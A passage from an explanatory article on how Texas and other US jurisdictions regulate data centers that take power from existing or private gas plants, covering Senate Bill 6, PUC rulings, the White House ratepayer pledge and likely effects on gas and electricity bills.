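Abbott remains governor until January 19, 2027, so developers have about two months to get permits before the pause on approvals that Hinojosa has promised, which would last until the legislature passes new laws. A pause on new permits would not affect the existing 26 GW.

### When a data center takes an existing plant's power

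When a data center buys the output of an existing plant instead of adding capacity by building a new one, it leaves less power for everyone else. Texas addresses this problem in Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. The law also requires customers of 75 MW or more to disclose information and to cut their demand in some circumstances.

The section on existing plants covers a "net metering arrangement", in which a power plant and its customer sit behind the same meter and the grid handles only the difference between the plant's output and the customer's use. The section applies to a new large customer and a plant that had registered with ERCOT as a stand-alone generator by September 1, 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *Co-location of Large Load Customer with Existing Generation Resource*. The plant's owner must notify ERCOT before starting. ERCOT then has 120 days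 to study the effect on reliability, and the PUC has 60 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or attach conditions, according to Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*. The PUC's detailed rule, published in April in the Texas Register (2026), keeps the same deadlines. The process should therefore take about six months, much less than the usual wait for a large grid connection.

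In return, the Freestone County approval of May 2026 gives the state the gas plant's full output on 30 minutes' notice when the grid is short. The plant is run by Calpine, a subsidiary of Constellation. Constellation has a 380 MW agreement there with the data center company CyrusOne, half of the 760 MW the state approved.

The PUC's first ruling under the law covered Crusoe's 260 MW data center in Armstrong County and the wind farm next to it. The law firm White & Case highlights two of the ruling's terms. In a grid emergency, the site must rely on its own output, not on batteries or generators elsewhere. If the arrangement causes a shared transmission line to carry at least 25% less power than expected, the companies are financially liable, so that households do not pay for the unused capacity. At Freestone, the data center could take 69% of the plant's output, so the liability term would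 matter a great deal there.

Chris Talley, a co-founder of GridTracker, wrote on LinkedIn that the Armstrong ruling in effect requires full backup capacity. He later cautioned in a message to Utility Dive that this was an "untested assumption", according to Construction Dive. For Freestone, 760 MW of backup generators would cost about $760 million at the usual $1 million per megawatt. But the condition there also lets the data center reduce its power use instead, so a company that can interrupt its training runs could need fewer generators. The next test is an application from Amazon and Vistra for a campus beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant.

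These conditions protect other customers in an emergency, but the rest of the time the grid has still lost a cheap source of power, and someone may have to build another. In 2023 a Bitcoin mine opened at the Wolf Hollow II gas plant in Granbury, with contracts for 300 MW of its output. A year later the plant's operator applied to add 352 MW of small turbines, which pollute more than larger ones. The operator may have wanted them anyway, but the similar capacity suggests they may have been meant to replace the power sold to the mine.

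Senate Bill 6's section on existing plants does not apply to new plants built for a data center, such as GW Ranch.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his 2026 State of the Union address. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on March 4; Anthropic did not. According to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*, the companies promised to build, buy or fund enough new generating capacity to cover their data centers' demand, and to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect them, without passing the cost on to homes or other businesses.

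In July the administration added 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives, 28 data center developers and 23 Republican governors to the pledge. NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities* describes the pledge as non-binding. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) nevertheless says the pledge "ensures" data centers will grow without raising electricity costs.

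A technology company's promise cannot ensure that households won't pay for its data centers, because state regulators decide how a utility divides its costs among its customers. If regulators spread the price of a new substation over everyone's bills, households will pay for part of it even if the data center pays its own bills in full. The pledge became more useful when utilities and governors joined, because utilities propose the rates and governors often appoint the regulators. AEP Ohio's rule that data centers must pay for 85% of the capacity they request protects households better, since the utility can enforce it.

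The pledge also gives companies a reason to build private gas plants. A company can keep its promise by funding a wind farm on the grid, as Google is doing in Minnesota, but it has to show that the new capacity covers its demand, and it still waits for a connection. With its own gas plant, it can say it has brought its own power and needed no grid upgrades. The pledge did not start the trend, since many of the largest plants were already under way by March, and the value of opening early would be enough to justify most of them.

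### Do private plants protect other customers?

Private plants clearly protect other utility customers from one risk. A utility that builds lines and power plants for a data center expects to recover the cost over decades. If the AI business shrinks and the data center closes, the remaining customers may have to pay for equipment they do not need. With a private plant, the plant's owner, its lenders and the technology company bear that loss.

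Other customers also give something up when a data center stays off the grid. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so a large, steady customer that pays its full share lowers the bill for the rest. An off-grid data center pays nothing toward existing lines. Whether other customers are better off without it depends on the terms it would have accepted to connect.

Gas is harder to separate from everyone else's bills, because private plants buy it in the same market as utilities and homes. GW Ranch would need about 1 billion cubic feet a day to supply 5 GW. At that rate, and with plants running at 60% of capacity as BloombergNEF's journalists assumed for their emissions estimate, the national demand would be:

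| Private plants running | Average output | Gas needed (billion cubic feet a day) |
|---|---|---|
| All 126 GW in BloombergNEF's August count | 76 GW | About 15 |
| A quarter of them | 19 GW | About 4 |
| The 20.7 GW running or under construction in November | 12 GW | About 2.5 |

In a 2025 outlook, the research firm East Daley Analytics expected new power plants for data centers, on or off the grid, to add 7 billion cubic feet a day to gas demand. It expected Gulf Coast exports to add as much as 12 billion, and US production to rise by as much as 20% by 2030 to meet the new demand. Exports would therefore probably raise gas prices more than private plants would, unless developers build a far larger share of their planned plants than usual. Wood Mackenzie, another research firm, expects data centers to raise gas and electricity prices.

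If gas rises by $1 per million Btu, a household that burns 50 million Btu a year for heating and uses 10 MWh of electricity would pay roughly $75–115 more a year. Heating accounts for $50 of that, and the rest depends on the local electricity market. In Texas, the last plant needed to meet demand sets the wholesale price for all plants, and that plant usually burns gas. At a heat rate of 6,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, electricity would rise by up to $6.50 per MWh, or $65 a year for this household. A utility that passes on only its own fuel costs and gets 40% of its power from gas would add $26. No one can confidently predict how much private plants will raise gas prices, because drillers respond to higher prices by producing more.

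The grid would also burn gas to serve these data centers, so only part of the effect comes from building plants privately. Combined-cycle plants on the grid would use about a fifth less gas for the same electricity, so compared with them, private plants would add around 3 billion cubic feet a day of demand for the full 126 GW. If the grid used new wind and solar farms instead, nearly all of the 15 billion would be extra. State policy on wind and solar therefore affects energy bills too. Aurora Energy Research calculated for the Texas Association of Business that restricting new wind and solar farms would raise Texas power prices by 14% by 2035. The strictest of the restrictions proposed in the legislature in 2025 failed to pass.

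Private plants also take scarce turbines from utilities, which cannot get new delivery slots for large ones until after 2030.

The cost of backup may prove the most contentious issue. Suppose a 1 GW data center with its own plant asks for a grid connection to use only when the plant fails. The utility has to keep 1 GW of line and generating capacity ready for it, because all of a plant's machines can stop at once, as they did at Vantage's site in Virginia. If the data center pays only for the electricity it uses, it might pay for a few hours a year while other customers pay the rest of the cost of keeping that capacity ready. Charging the data center for the capacity it reserves would solve this, but would also remove much of the saving from having its own plant.

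Texas regulators approved a $500 million gas plant that El Paso's local utility will build for Meta, on condition that Meta pays all of its costs, according to Walton (2026), in *Texas PUC approves El Paso Electric’s $500M gas plant to serve Meta*. The plant should start in 2027 without a grid connection and could connect later. Meta clearly should pay while the plant serves only Meta, but if it also serves the city, the utility will have to divide the cost of the plant and its fuel between Meta and its other customers. The regulators asked state lawmakers to address the cost issue.

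### Other states and Congress

In many states, a company that sells electricity to another company becomes a public utility, and the state regulates its prices and service. That can stop a firm like Williams or VoltaGrid from supplying a data center. New Hampshire and Utah passed laws in 2025 that let private suppliers serve customers off the public grid without becoming ordinary regulated utilities. Ohio's 2025 law instead speeds up projects through 45-day approvals, and New Mexico's lets private microgrids avoid the state's renewable energy requirements. In New York, by contrast, Governor Kathy Hochul in July 2026 ordered a one-year pause on building the largest data centers, however they are powered.

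FERC is reviewing the proposals that grid operators filed in November for connecting large loads. The proposals could shorten the wait that drives companies to build their own plants, but they do not cover ERCOT.

Congress may also turn the pledge into law. In July the House Committee on Energy and Commerce unanimously passed a similar bill, Missoula Current reported. Its sponsors are Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat. The unanimous vote is a good sign for the bill, and electricity prices worry voters of both parties. But the bill will have to start again if it does not become law before a new Congress takes office in January 2027.
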